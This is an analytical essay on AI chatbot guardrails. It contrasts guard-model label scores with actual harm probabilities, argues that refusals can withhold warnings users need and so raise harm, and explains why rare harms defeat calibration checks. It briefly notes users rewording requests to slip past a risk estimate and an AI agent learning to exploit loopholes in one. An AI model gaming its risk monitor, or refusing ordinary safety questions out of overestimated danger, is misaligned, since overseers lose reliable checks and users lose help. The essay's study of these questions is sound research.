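On these figures, refusing more than doubles the probability of the event, because careful users don't get the warning they need. If 0.1% of users, rather than 0.01%, wanted to hurt someone, the probability would be about 22.8 per million with an answer and 20.8 with a refusal, so answering would be slightly more dangerous. The guard score would be 0.85 in both cases.

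The two numbers differ in what they depend on, how a refusal affects them and how anyone could check them:

| | Guard score | Event probability |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | The wording and the labelling policy | The user's aims, what they already know, what else they can find and what they do next |
| Effect of a refusal | None | Can lower it, raise it or leave it alone |
| How to check it | Have reviewers label a sample | Follow users and record what happens |

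Whether a request counts as dangerous chemistry doesn't depend on whether the chatbot answers it, so an operator can label refused requests as easily as answered ones. But the harm event has two probabilities, one if the chatbot answers and one if it refuses, and the operator needs both.

The log-odds rule would allow this answer on the first set of figures because the change is negative. But Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and they say that situations where withholding it carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Many requests about chemicals, medicines and self-harm probably carry that risk. The choice of event also matters, because an operator who named only deliberate poisoning would leave out the accidents that a good answer prevents.

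Reviewers can check the guard score with fairly little work. By labeling 1,000 requests that score close to 0.85, they can estimate the share with the label to within about 2 percentage points. Measuring the rate of the harm event is harder, because an operator would have to answer about two million such requests to expect even ten hospital visits, and would have to find out about each visit. To measure the effect of refusing, the operator could refuse requests at random, but detecting the difference between 4.8 and 11.8 events per million with 80% reliability would take about 2.7 million households in each group. No responsible operator would run that experiment on requests for help with a weapon.

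### Does a Bayesian need to be calibrated?

Bayesian probabilities still need such checks, even though they follow from evidence by fixed rules. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated when forecasting a sequence of events, such as rain on successive days.

The result concerns what forecasters believe about their own calibration. A coherent forecaster may have good reason to expect good calibration under their own model of the weather, but that model can be wrong. Dawid called the result's implications for the theory of coherence "destructive" because real forecasters can turn out to be badly calibrated.

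Oakes (1985) showed that if the chance of rain depends on the forecast, every possible forecast can be wrong, however coherent the forecaster is. For example, it might rain with 80% probability whenever the forecast is 30%, and with 30% probability whenever the forecast is 70%. Unlike the weather, people who want to misuse a chatbot do react to its guardrail. If they keep rewording a request until its estimated harm probability is low, the requests with low estimates become more dangerous than estimated. Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a similar worry about an AI agent that learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

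*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews when a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. Such a forecaster always expects it if they learn the outcome of every earlier event before making the next forecast, but only under a further condition if they don't. A guardrail gets no feedback on what would have followed the answers it withheld, so its overestimates of danger are likely to last longer than its underestimates. If it greatly overestimates the danger of questions about cleaning products, it will refuse them all, and no one will see that the answers would have been harmless. If it underestimates the danger, hospital visits could eventually reveal the error, provided that someone connects them to the chatbot.

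A working guardrail would have two sources of error. The ideal posterior can differ from the real frequency of harm because there are too few data, the prior is poor or the true theory is missing. The neural network's estimate can also differ from the ideal posterior. More computing power reduces only the second error. The network's output is a score, like a guard model's, until someone compares it with outcomes. An operator could recalibrate it with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, but those methods need examples in which the harm event happened.

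For rare events, there are almost no such examples. Suppose the network gives each answer a one-in-a-million chance of harm, but the real chance is one in 100,000. The estimate is then ten times too low, but there is still a 37% chance that the first 100,000 answers lead to no harm. The operator would need about 300,000 answers without any harm to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence. A low ECE doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a program that gave every cleaning question a harm probability of zero would have an ECE of about 0.000005.

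The operator could check the network on more common events, such as calls to a poison advice line. Good calibration there would be encouraging, but the operator would still have to assume something about how many calls end in a hospital visit.

### Classifiers that predict recorded outcomes

Applying Bayes' rule to a label gives the probability of the label, not of harm. LLaDA-Guard, for example, uses the rule to estimate the probability that a text has the label "unsafe". The same problem remains when a label is named after a harmful event. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, from the University of Washington, describes C3LLM, a method that puts upper and lower limits on a chatbot's "probability of catastrophic risk". A ChatGPT-based judge labels the chatbot's responses as catastrophic or not, and the Clopper–Pearson method is used to calculate the limits from the count. The limits therefore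 apply to how often the judge would use the label for responses in a chosen set of conversations. They account for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes, and they can be high even if no catastrophe occurs.

An ordinary classifier can also estimate the probability of a harm event, without a prior or a set of theories, if its training data record that event. For example, a social network has records of when people close their accounts. It could train a classifier to predict whether the target of a comment will close their account within a month, then check the scores on new comments. If the target closes their account within a month after 3,000 of the 100,000 comments that score 0.03, that score is a calibrated probability of the harm event for those comments.

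Such a score includes harm that removing the comment would not prevent, because some people who receive insults were about to leave anyway. Suppose the social network removes a random half of these comments before the targets see them, and 2.8% of the targets of removed comments close their accounts, compared with 3% of the other targets. Removal then prevents one closure per 500 comments. An operator deciding whether to remove a comment should weigh that 0.2-point difference, not the full 3%. The calibration can also fail when the base rate changes or people write differently, as it does for labels.

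Training a classifier to predict harm from past outcomes works when the harm is common and reliably recorded. A classifier trained on millions of chatbot conversations, none of which led to a chemical weapons attack, could only learn to predict that no conversation will. A Bayesian estimate can draw on other evidence, such as how many people seek such weapons, how many could get the materials, and how much a chatbot's answer would improve their chances. Experts can examine each figure separately, even though they can't check the final probability against outcomes. But errors in the figures multiply, so if each of the three could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27.
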